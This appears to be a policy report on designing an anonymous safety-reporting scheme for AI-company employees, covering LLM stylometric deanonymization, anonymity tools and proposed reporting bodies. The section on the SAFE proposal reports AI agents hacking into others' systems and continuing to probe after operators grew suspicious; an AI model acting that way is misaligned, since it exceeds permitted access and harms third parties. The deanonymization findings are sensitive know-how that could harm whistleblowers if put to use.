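The most relevant test for AI employees used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. An AI company trying to identify a reporter would have a much shorter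 list of candidates.

The risk depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people whose names it rated as very familiar, and none by people it rated as unknown. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes informal tests with a similar pattern, in which an earlier Claude model recognised unpublished 150-word passages by the journalist Kelsey Piper but could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names. An evaluator who has published many papers and blog posts is therefore at greater risk of being identified than a colleague who has never published.

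An employer may be able to identify an anonymous reporter by writing style, because it has years of internal messages from everyone on the team. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested an AI agent on news articles. When the agent had to search the web for possible authors, its shortlist of 20 included the right one only 1.2% of the time. When it had a database of authors' earlier articles, the shortlist included the right one 78.1% of the time. The agent used GPT-4.1, a much weaker model than today's best, so current agents might do better.

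AI companies' safeguards offer little protection. The Claude models refused fewer than 2% of the requests Desai and colleagues made through the developer interface, and an AI company could presumably run its own model without those safeguards.

A company could also identify the wrong person. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in who wrote a recent public text, it was wrong 13% of the time. Someone could also frame a colleague by imitating their writing style. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users, then tried to identify the author of each one. For 74 of the 166 users who were familiar to it and whom it could recognise from their real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated.

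### Whether rewriting protects the author

Rewriting a report with AI makes its writer harder to identify, but not enough to rely on. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the style of texts while keeping their meaning. For 398 private reviews by six people, the share that Argon and Opus 5.5 could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. Research papers were much harder to disguise, and Opus 5.5's accuracy on them fell only from 35% to 31%. Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, was not included in this test and might have attributed more of the rewritten texts correctly.

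Rewriting hides who wrote a text partly by making people sound alike. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that three language models all moved personal narratives towards a similar style. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) uses this effect deliberately by moving each text towards the average style of a group of similar writers. Zhang and Zhang instead have their agent explain which features revealed the author and then tell a model to change them.

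If the evaluator uses the employer's own model to rewrite the report, a draft could end up on the employer's servers. A scheme could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers and rewriting every report before anyone else sees it.

Short answers may be a simpler defence. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of 29 stories with fewer than 500 words, but 43% of 30 stories with more than 4,000. These samples are small, but *AuthBench* (2026) found the same trend with other models. One model's five best guesses included a correct match for 14% of short documents and 54% of very long ones. An evaluator would therefore probably reveal less of their style by answering a few specific questions on a form than by filling a blank page.

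### Facts that survive rewriting

Even a perfectly disguised report contains facts about somebody's work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI agents could identify people from such facts. They summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links. An agent that searched the web correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

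These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful about privacy than a whistleblower would be. A second test used interviews with scientists about how they used AI, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. These interviews are closer to a de-identified safety report. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine. Lermen and colleagues could check these matches only by hand, so the true number is uncertain.

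Small details can identify a person when combined. In a test that matched two sets of film comments by the same person, the attack identified 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A reporter who includes one seemingly harmless detail in each of ten messages could run the same risk.

Software that removes names and dates may miss other details that identify the reporter. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. A sentence such as "the test stopped because the launch team needed the machines" contains no name or date, but everyone on the evaluator's team might recognise it. The reporter should therefore read the text before it is published, as happens at CROSS.

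How an editor removes a detail can also affect whether someone tries to trace the report. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) warns that visible deletions show that a document is sensitive and may attract people who want to identify its subject. Replacing "a test of help with anthrax" with "a safety test" is less conspicuous than blacking it out.

### Software that hides the sender

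Several tools can hide the connection between a reporter and a scheme, or the reporter's identity within a group.

| Tool | What it hides, and from whom | What it assumes | Use and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | The sender's identity and location, from the recipient and anyone watching the network | Honest recipients and a safe device | Major news organisations use it; auditors have tested it repeatedly |
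| GlobaLeaks | The sender's identity, from the organisation that receives the report | Correct setup and prompt updates | In use, with seven audits from 2013 to 2024 and another in 2026 |
| CoverDrop | Whether someone is sending a report at all, from anyone watching the network | Many ordinary users, an honest recipient and a phone without spyware | In the Guardian's app since 2025; audited in 2024 |
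| Anonymous credentials | Which member of a group sent the report, from the recipient | A large enough group | No known use in an AI reporting scheme |
| Callisto | An allegation, from everyone else, until another one matches it | Users who identify the accused in the same way | Built for survivors of sexual assault at US colleges |

A SecureDrop source connects through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's location, and receives a codename for collecting replies. News organisations have to keep the servers on their own premises. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) explains that cloud hosting would be easier but riskier, because the current system lacks end-to-end encryption and someone could force the hosting company to reveal information. The paper proposes a new protocol that adds end-to-end encryption and does not require the source's device to store anything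 between visits. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which develops SecureDrop, planned to start adding the protocol in 2026.

7ASecurity's *SecureDrop Security Audit* (2024) found three vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed. The auditors also warned of the risks if a journalist was malicious or an attacker took over the journalist's computer. A professional body would face the same risks from its own staff.

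GlobaLeaks is open-source software that organisations can use to run their own reporting sites. In June 2026 a security company examined its code with the help of language models. *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (Ongaro and Fiorillo, 2026) reports 29 confirmed vulnerabilities and 12 ways to overload the service, for about $3,140 in model costs. One flaw let a recipient recover an attachment that the system should have kept masked. Human experts still had to separate the real problems from many false alarms. GlobaLeaks (2026) says that all the confirmed vulnerabilities are fixed in version 5.0.96 and later, but organisations running older versions may still have them.

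Seven earlier audits had not made the software safe from a cheap new method, so a professional body would need to pay for regular testing and install updates quickly. This could be expensive for a small scheme.

### Hiding among ordinary users

Encryption hides what a message says, but not that somebody sent it. If the evaluator's phone connects to a reporting service the night before a report reaches the company, the timing alone may be enough to cause suspicion. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, describe a system that the University of Cambridge and the Guardian designed to solve this problem:

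1. Every copy of the Guardian's news app regularly sends an encrypted message of a fixed length. Almost all of these are dummies.
2. When someone writes to a journalist, the app sends the real message in place of the next dummy. Nobody watching the network can tell the difference.
3. A server on the newspaper's premises discards the dummies, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch, still encrypted. It adds new dummies so that the batch always has the same size.
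4. Journalists' apps download the whole batch, but each journalist can open only messages addressed to them.
5. Replies return in the same way. The sender's app includes a random digital key with each message, which lets the journalist continue the conversation without knowing who the sender is.

CoverDrop carries only short text messages, so documents need another route. Its designers assume that an opponent can watch all internet traffic and take control of the cloud services, but they trust the newspaper not to betray a source. Open Technology Fund's *About CoverDrop* reports that the 2024 audit found no critical or high-severity problems. The developers fixed all seven medium-severity ones. The audit covered the shared code but not the Guardian's own apps.

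To copy this system, a professional body would need an app that many AI employees already used for something else, such as news or membership. Having an app only for reporting safety violations would look suspicious. If only three people on the evaluator's team had it, the company could narrow its search to those three.

### Proving employment without giving a name

Hugenroth and colleagues found that sources seldom stay completely anonymous to the journalist, because journalists often check where a source works.

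A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could confirm where someone works without revealing their name. Suppose the evaluator's company gives each employee an electronically signed digital identity card. Software on the evaluator's own device could use the card to prove that the company signed a card for them, without showing the card or the name on it. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes work at Google and Microsoft that creates such proofs from existing kinds of signed credentials, so a company might not have to cooperate with the scheme or even know about it.

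A professional body could also issue the cards. It would check each member's employment once, when they joined, and a member could later prove their status without revealing which member they were. But if only four people at a company had joined, a proof would narrow the possible reporters to those four.

*Crypto-Book* (2014) describes an older design, Crypto-Drop, in which a source signs a document as one member of a chosen group and sends it through SecureDrop. The journalist can check that someone in the group signed it, but not who. If the evaluator signed as one of a company's 3,000 employees, the signature would reveal little about their identity but would not show that they could have known about the test. Narrowing the group to the 40 people on the team would make the report more believable and the evaluator easier to find.

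The scheme also has to limit the personal details it requests. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) points out that these credentials cannot stop anyone from linking people through the details a recipient requests. If a scheme asks for a company, a team and a start date, the answers could identify the evaluator even if the cryptography works perfectly.

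Some credential systems can also show that two reports came from the same card without showing whose card it was. This would stop one employee from posing as several, but it would not prove that any of the reports were true.

Callisto's software implements an information escrow. It is designed to encrypt each allegation so that even the operator cannot read it until another user names the same person. For AI safety, the software would need to match reports by test or form instead of by person, and two witnesses might describe the same test differently.

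### Questions without names, and court orders

A codename or random key lets the people running a reporting scheme ask a reporter questions without learning who the reporter is. But if each yes-or-no answer fits half of the remaining people, three answers narrow a team of 40 to five possible reporters.

The safest questions are those the whole team could answer. The scheme could ask what options the test form offers, then check the answer against the blank forms it has collected. A correct answer would support the evaluator's account and leave the anonymity set at 40. To find out how serious the shortcut was, the scheme could ask whether more than half the test ran, which would reveal less than the exact stopping time. It should also let the evaluator refuse to answer.

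A court cannot make a reporting scheme hand over a name or a visitor's IP address that it never recorded, even if the scheme has little money for lawyers. CoverDrop's server runs without storage for a similar reason, so anyone who switched it off and seized it should find little of use. End-to-end encryption also limits what a hosting company could reveal.

The text of the report is more likely to reveal who wrote it. A court could order the scheme to hand over any text it still has, and the company could then compare the facts with its document logs and the style with its employees' emails. It is therefore worth deleting the original after de-identification, even if the report never had a name on it. The scheme should delete originals on a fixed timetable, because destroying a document after a court has asked for it would usually be illegal.

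### Hiding one company among six

A company is much harder to hide than a person when only six companies could be responsible. Even a blind guess would be right one time in six. Three yes-or-no facts, each true of half the remaining companies, will usually leave only one. For example, a published account might reveal that the developer releases its models' weights, launched a model in October and uses outside contractors for its biological tests. Each fact looks harmless, but the public could check all three.

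When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, their attack identified 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. This suggests that even a much larger pool of candidates gives only modest protection, and an AI company could be mistaken for only five others.

Before publishing a finding, a scheme could test whether it reveals the company by giving the draft to 12 trusted people who know the industry and asking each of them separately to name the company. With six companies, blind guessing would produce about two correct answers, with less than a 1% chance of six or more. If six people got it right, the draft would need fewer details. The test could mislead if everyone guessed the company with the worst recent publicity, but the scheme would still learn that the public might blame that company, whether or not it was responsible.

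Including smaller developers, contractors and outside evaluators in a reporting channel would increase the number of people who might have written a report. That would work for a report about a badly designed form, which a company of any size might use, but not for one about a problem that only the most capable models can have, because readers would immediately rule out the smaller companies.

None of these methods prevents managers from recognizing their own company. A professional body could honestly promise the evaluator that it does not know their name and will not publish the company's, but it should tell them before they decide whether to send the report that it cannot guarantee nobody will guess.

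## Designs proposed for an AI reporting scheme

Even when software hides the sender well, people still have to receive the report, decide whether to believe it and act on it. Researchers, nonprofits and companies have proposed several ways to organise this work for AI. Two nonprofits already advise individual AI employees who are worried about something at work, but they do not write safety standards.

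### Advice before a report

In 2024 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a safety hotline through which AI employees could ask outside experts about a worry before deciding whether to make a formal report. AIWI now runs a similar service, described in its *Third Opinion*. An employee submits a question anonymously, leaving out confidential information and anything that identifies the employer. AIWI's staff help refine the question, find independent experts and pass on their answers. They delete the conversation after 21 days without activity and do not act on a question without the employee's consent.

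The evaluator could ask, "Is it ever acceptable to record a dangerous-capability test as complete when part of it did not run?" An expert could answer without knowing anything about the company. But answers can take several weeks, which is too slow if a release is days away. The experts may let a question inform their research but cannot reveal where it came from, so a standards committee would learn little from the exchange.

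An employee who is still worried can ask AIWI to introduce them to lawyers and help with legal costs. Most whistleblower support organisations have no AI specialists, so AIWI also offers these organisations technical advisers.

### Psst's digital safe

The nonprofit Psst runs a working information escrow, an online deposit box called the "safe", for people who work in technology or government. Time reported at its launch in January 2025 that users can speak to a lawyer immediately or ask Psst to do nothing until somebody else raises a similar concern. If that happens and both people consent, Psst puts them in touch.

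The lawyers then help the group decide whether to approach a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator. When Jones (2025) wrote *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, Psst's five employees matched the reports themselves. Psst says legal privilege protects what people put in the safe, an advantage a professional body would not automatically have.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototype software that could match reports without letting staff read the unmatched ones. Each person tags a disclosure with a company and a type of problem, such as "AI safety". The software encrypts the disclosure and divides it among independent servers, which release it only when enough disclosures with the same tags have arrived. Because the tags are so broad, the software could match reports from two witnesses to the unfinished test even if they described it differently.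 However, it could also match the evaluator's report with a colleague's complaint about an unrelated chatbot, which would not corroborate it.

The lab also built ways to prove where someone works. In one, the person sends a unique code, disguised as a grocery list, from their work email address. The employer's mail system would presumably log that message, and a grocery list sent to an unfamiliar address might look odd in a leak investigation. Another uses a browser extension to confirm that the person has a verified work address on LinkedIn, without collecting their name. This seems safer because it does not involve the employer's email.

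### Government hosts

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report incidents and hazards. NIST would probably run the hub, because it works with companies on standards but does not enforce rules. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report could see more of its data.

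NIST could turn the findings into guidance itself, which would avoid a slow handover to another organisation. But the plan lets staff share reports with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which, unlike NIST, enforce the law. Croxton and colleagues want to limit penalties for companies that come forward voluntarily, but a company's lawyers might not rely on that. They estimate the cost at $10–25 million a year, a rough figure based on the budgets of other programmes rather than on an expected number of reports.

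Beri and Baker propose an enforcement channel in which insiders would send tips to a government whistleblower office, anonymously if they wished, through a lawyer or an online platform. The office would investigate and pay successful whistleblowers a share of any fine. It could also advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, which would help employees whose company has a vaguely worded framework.

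Such an office would need many staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees sift these tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each a year. An AI office would cover a much smaller industry, but its tips would be harder to assess.

### Reports from companies

Other proposals rely on companies to report on themselves. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers send safety information to government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed would receive other developers' information, and commercially sensitive details would go to government alone.

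*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford (2025), proposes collecting incident data in a standard format from developers and the people who use their models. The system is meant to connect with government databases and prepare the way for enforceable rules. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report safety incidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department.

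These designs would probably miss the unfinished test. If the company's records listed the test as complete, an honest compliance officer would pass the error on to the government.

FLARE-AI, an open-source system released in July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw in an AI model once and sends the report to every organisation that needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at the demonstration stage. The system is better suited to a user who finds a weakness shared by several models than to an employee who sees a false record.

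### SAFE and the missing immunity

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the closest thing to an industry-wide scheme, but it is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face among the drafters and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. In September the alliance became part of the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

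Members would report any incident in which an AI system entered somebody else's computers without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator became suspicious. They would also report some near misses. A company could not excuse itself by explaining that the model thought it was in a simulation. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would:

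- warn affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
- publish preliminary facts within 30 days, when appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests SAFE could also publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks.

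The main criticism is that companies would be volunteering evidence against themselves. Members would have to preserve prompts, credentials and a record of everything the AI agent did. TinyFish, a software vendor, points out in its newsletter that the draft leaves regulators and injured parties with all their legal rights, so a lawyer suing the company could demand those records. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the draft, and the companies whose models caused the summer's best-known incidents were not members.

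Experience in other industries makes the criticism plausible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

Immunity from fines might do little to encourage reporting, however. A reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* observes that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake without a report, whereas the public learned of the summer's AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. A company that expects nobody to find out has little use for immunity. If a regulator had a 5% chance of discovering a violation that carried SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, immunity would save the company $50,000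 on average, while a lawsuit or bad publicity could cost far more. Legal privilege like that for American hospitals' error reports would therefore be a better incentive and easier to defend in public.

The CircleID article, by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, criticises SAFE for having no public institution in NASA's role. The draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina's rule for publication, "reports confidential, lessons public", would be a good one for any host. Under it, the company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it could not decide alone whether to publish.

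| Design | Who reports | Who receives | What it hides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI's Third Opinion | AI employees | AIWI, then chosen experts | The employee and the company | Advice |
| Psst | Technology and government workers | Psst's lawyers | The report, until the worker seeks advice or a match appears | Legal advice and perhaps a joint disclosure |
| Federation of American Scientists' hub | Companies, researchers, the public | NIST | The contributor's name, from everyone but staff | Warnings, guidance and standards |
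| Beri and Baker's office | Insiders | A government office | The whistleblower's name | Investigation, fines and rewards |
| Kolt and colleagues' framework | Developers | Government, other developers, experts | Commercial details, from everyone but government | Better safeguards and regulation |
| SAFE | Member organisations | An independent exchange | The confidential report, though not always the incident | Shared controls and public findings |

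### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compare American reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, medicine, dams and pesticides, and set out the choices a designer has to make, but they do not propose a scheme of their own. They find that few systems work as both a learning channel and an enforcement channel, so an industry that wants both usually needs more than one system.

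They also find that people tend to trust a host that has no power to punish them, but this trust is not enough to make companies join and stay. NASA runs the railway scheme as well as the aviation one, yet only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined it, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. An AI scheme could have the same difficulty, because developers compete fiercely and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the airlines' own reporting programmes.

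Vague rules about what to report also leave incidents unreported. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had taken the key. A voluntary AI scheme can avoid this by accepting any safety concern and giving examples, because nobody has to prove that a report meets a threshold.

These comparisons help in choosing a host, but Wei and Heim deliberately leave out whistleblowing. A system that works when an airline reports a fault may not work when an evaluator reports an AI developer.

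### Professional bodies as hosts

Three obvious candidates to run the scheme are IEEE, an international engineering society that writes technical standards; ACM, a society for computing researchers and practitioners; and BCS, the British chartered institute for IT. None appears to run a confidential reporting scheme for AI safety, so their suitability is a matter of judgement, although CROSS shows that engineering institutions can run such a scheme in another field.

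A professional body cannot fine an AI company, does not compete with it, and has members who can judge a technical report. IEEE could take a finding to its own standards committees. BCS would benefit from UK law, which can protect a disclosure to an outside body, but most of the leading developers are American. ACM's code of ethics already tells members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and a scheme would give them somewhere to send those reports.

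Unlike NASA, these bodies can discipline their own members, so an evaluator who had signed the false test record might fear a misconduct complaint. The host would have to promise that nobody could use a report in a disciplinary case, and keep the reporting staff separate from those who handle complaints. It should also accept reports from non-members, since people can work in AI without joining a society.

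A separate company owned by two or more societies, as CROSS is, looks like the best arrangement. It could have its own staff, accounts and servers, and IEEE's committees could still receive its findings. NIST would have more money and public authority, but its budget and priorities depend on Congress and the administration. SAFE would have better access to technical evidence but closer ties to the companies it studied.

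### Choices for the scheme

| Choice | Suggested design | Main alternative | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A company that professional bodies own jointly | NIST or an industry alliance | Evidence favours a host that cannot punish; choosing a professional body is judgement |
| Funding | Several funders on fixed terms | One government grant | Judgement |
| Intake | A short form and a two-way inbox, with names optional | Names required, as at CROSS | Evidence supports two-way contact; optional names are judgement |
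| Verification | Questions that staff can check against companies' blank forms | Proof of employment from everyone | Judgement; the new proof-of-employment tools are prototypes |
| De-identification | Before experts see the report, with the reporter checking the text | Removing details just before publication | Evidence from long use at CROSS, but in a much larger industry |
| Urgent dangers | A first reading within one working day, and help to reach a regulator | Treating every report at the same speed | Judgement, with some support from NASA's quick alerts |
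| Records | No company documents; staff delete the original after de-identification | Keeping full evidence | Evidence that people fear legal demands; the timing is judgement |
| Referral to enforcement | The reporter decides, except when lives are in immediate danger | Staff refer every apparent violation | Evidence favours separate channels; the exception is judgement |
| Publication | Public lessons without company names | Lessons for members only | Established practice in aviation and construction; its effect on AI reports is unknown |

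The scheme needs a funding rule that companies cannot weaken later. If no developer could provide more than 5% of the budget, six developers would provide at most 30%, and the scheme could survive if any one of them withdrew. The rest could come from membership fees, foundations and a regulator. Three-year commitments would stop a funder from withdrawing as soon as it disliked an alert.

CROSS and CIRAS do not make names optional, but the scheme has reason to, because American law would give its reporters little protection if their names were revealed.

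The exception for urgent dangers is the hardest choice. If a reporter describes a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, says the company will release it tomorrow, and refuses to contact a regulator, staff could hardly do nothing. But passing on every serious report would turn the scheme into an enforcement channel. A narrow rule would let staff warn a regulator only if they believed that people might soon die, and the warning would identify only the model and the danger. The form should state this rule before its first question so that anyone who cannot accept it can stop there, as an unknown number of people will.

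### From first contact to a clause

Under this design, the evaluator's report could proceed as follows. The events and dates are invented.

1. **Advice.** The evaluator asks AIWI the general question about unfinished tests. An expert replies that the record should have shown what did not run. A lawyer then explains that a report to the attorney general may have legal protection, whereas a report to the scheme alone probably does not.
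2. **First contact, day 1.** At home, on a personal device, the evaluator opens the scheme's form. It warns that the staff cannot rerun a test or guarantee that nobody will guess who wrote the report. It asks what happened, how the evaluator knows, how many others know, and whether anyone is in danger now. The evaluator writes that a dangerous-capability test stopped early, that the record says "complete", and that about five people saw the log.
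3. **First reading, day 2.** The company plans to release the model in two weeks. The early results were unremarkable, so the staff do not use the exception for threats to life. They tell the evaluator that the scheme cannot act before the release and explain how to contact the attorney general. With only four other possible suspects, the evaluator decides against it, and the company releases the model without the full test.
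4. **Verification, week 1.** Through the inbox, the staff ask which results the test form allows. The evaluator answers "passed", "failed" and "complete". Anyone on the 40-person team could have known that.
5. **De-identification, week 3.** The staff write: "A developer recorded a safety test as complete when it had stopped early for lack of computing time. The form had no other suitable option." The evaluator asks them to remove the reason, because colleagues would remember the shortage. The staff make the change and delete the original report.
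6. **Comparison, month 3.** Every year, the scheme asks all six leading developers for blank copies of their safety forms, so this year's request does not reveal that anyone has complained. Five reply. Three of the forms have no way to record an unfinished test, and one of those offers exactly the options that the evaluator listed. This supports the evaluator's account of the form but does not prove that the test stopped early.
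7. **Publication, month 6.** After experts and a lawyer have reviewed the text, the scheme publishes an alert: "Three of five developers' test forms cannot record an unfinished test." It names no company and does not mention the false record.
8. **A proposed clause, month 8.** The professional body sends a standards committee its draft clause on test records, with an added requirement that any public summary label an unfinished test "incomplete". One developer objects that this label would mislead readers if 99% of the test had run.

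The committee settles on this wording for public comment:

> The record of a required test shall state how much of the test ran and, if it stopped early, who stopped it and why. Any public summary that lists the test shall state what share of it ran.

If the company later copies the clause into its safety framework, the next evaluator who sees a false record will have a clear violation to report and a stronger claim to legal protection. The scheme has not, however, forced a rerun of the original test or revealed whether a manager meant to deceive the public.

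### Little to offer engineers

Pilots file reports with NASA partly because doing so can protect their licence from suspension. AI engineers do not need a licence, so an AI reporting scheme cannot offer them a similar incentive. Copying NASA's forms and procedures will not fix this serious weakness.

If a scheme lacks one incentive to report, others may partly make up for it. Beri and Baker found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied seemed to have a moral motive, though many had doubted that anyone would act. If the motives of AI employees are similar, prompt replies and visible changes to standards could persuade some of them to report. Developers could also sign agreements not to punish people who use the scheme, as some American railways do, though the most hostile companies would be the least likely to sign.

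### Dependence on companies

Technology companies sponsor professional bodies' conferences, pay for some of their services and employ many of their members. A company could threaten to withdraw this support after an embarrassing alert. Limits on funding would protect the scheme's budget, but the professional bodies that own it could still lose sponsorship.

The owners could let the scheme's board, rather than their own executives, make the final decision on publication. The board could include people from consumer groups and universities, and publish any request from a funder to delay an alert. NASA and CROSS have kept reporters' names from the regulators that fund them, but neither case shows what would happen if the money came from companies named in the reports. If the societies could not accept these limits, a university or a public agency would be a better host.

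### Secrets and security

A report might reveal a trade secret, or a weakness that criminals could use. The simplest protection is to collect less information. AIWI says that Psst's safe does not accept large dumps of documents, and advises people to send no attachments when they first contact Psst. An AI scheme could go further and refuse all company documents.

This makes some reports impossible to check and some dangers difficult to describe. Publishing a flaw that lets users bypass a model's safeguards could help attackers, so the scheme could send the technical details only to the developers that need to fix it. Companies already exchange information about such weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public alert could wait until the developers had fixed the flaw, with a deadline so that they could not delay it indefinitely.

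### Too few reports

An AI reporting scheme might receive very few reports. AIWI has documented six cases from named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from inside leading AI and technology companies, though these are only the cases it chose to describe.

A few reports can still reveal a fault that several companies share. Suppose five people at each of six companies notice the same faulty form, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will report it. If only one company has the fault, the chance falls to 41%. If fear reduces each person's chance of reporting to 2%, the chance of at least one report is 45% for the shared fault and only 10% for the fault at a single company.

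Accepting reports of near misses would help, because near misses are much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The scheme could also study public incidents and run garbled surveys to look for unreported problems. Before spending millions of dollars a year, the owners could run a two-year trial and decide in advance what would count as failure, such as receiving fewer than ten usable reports or finding nothing a standards committee could use.
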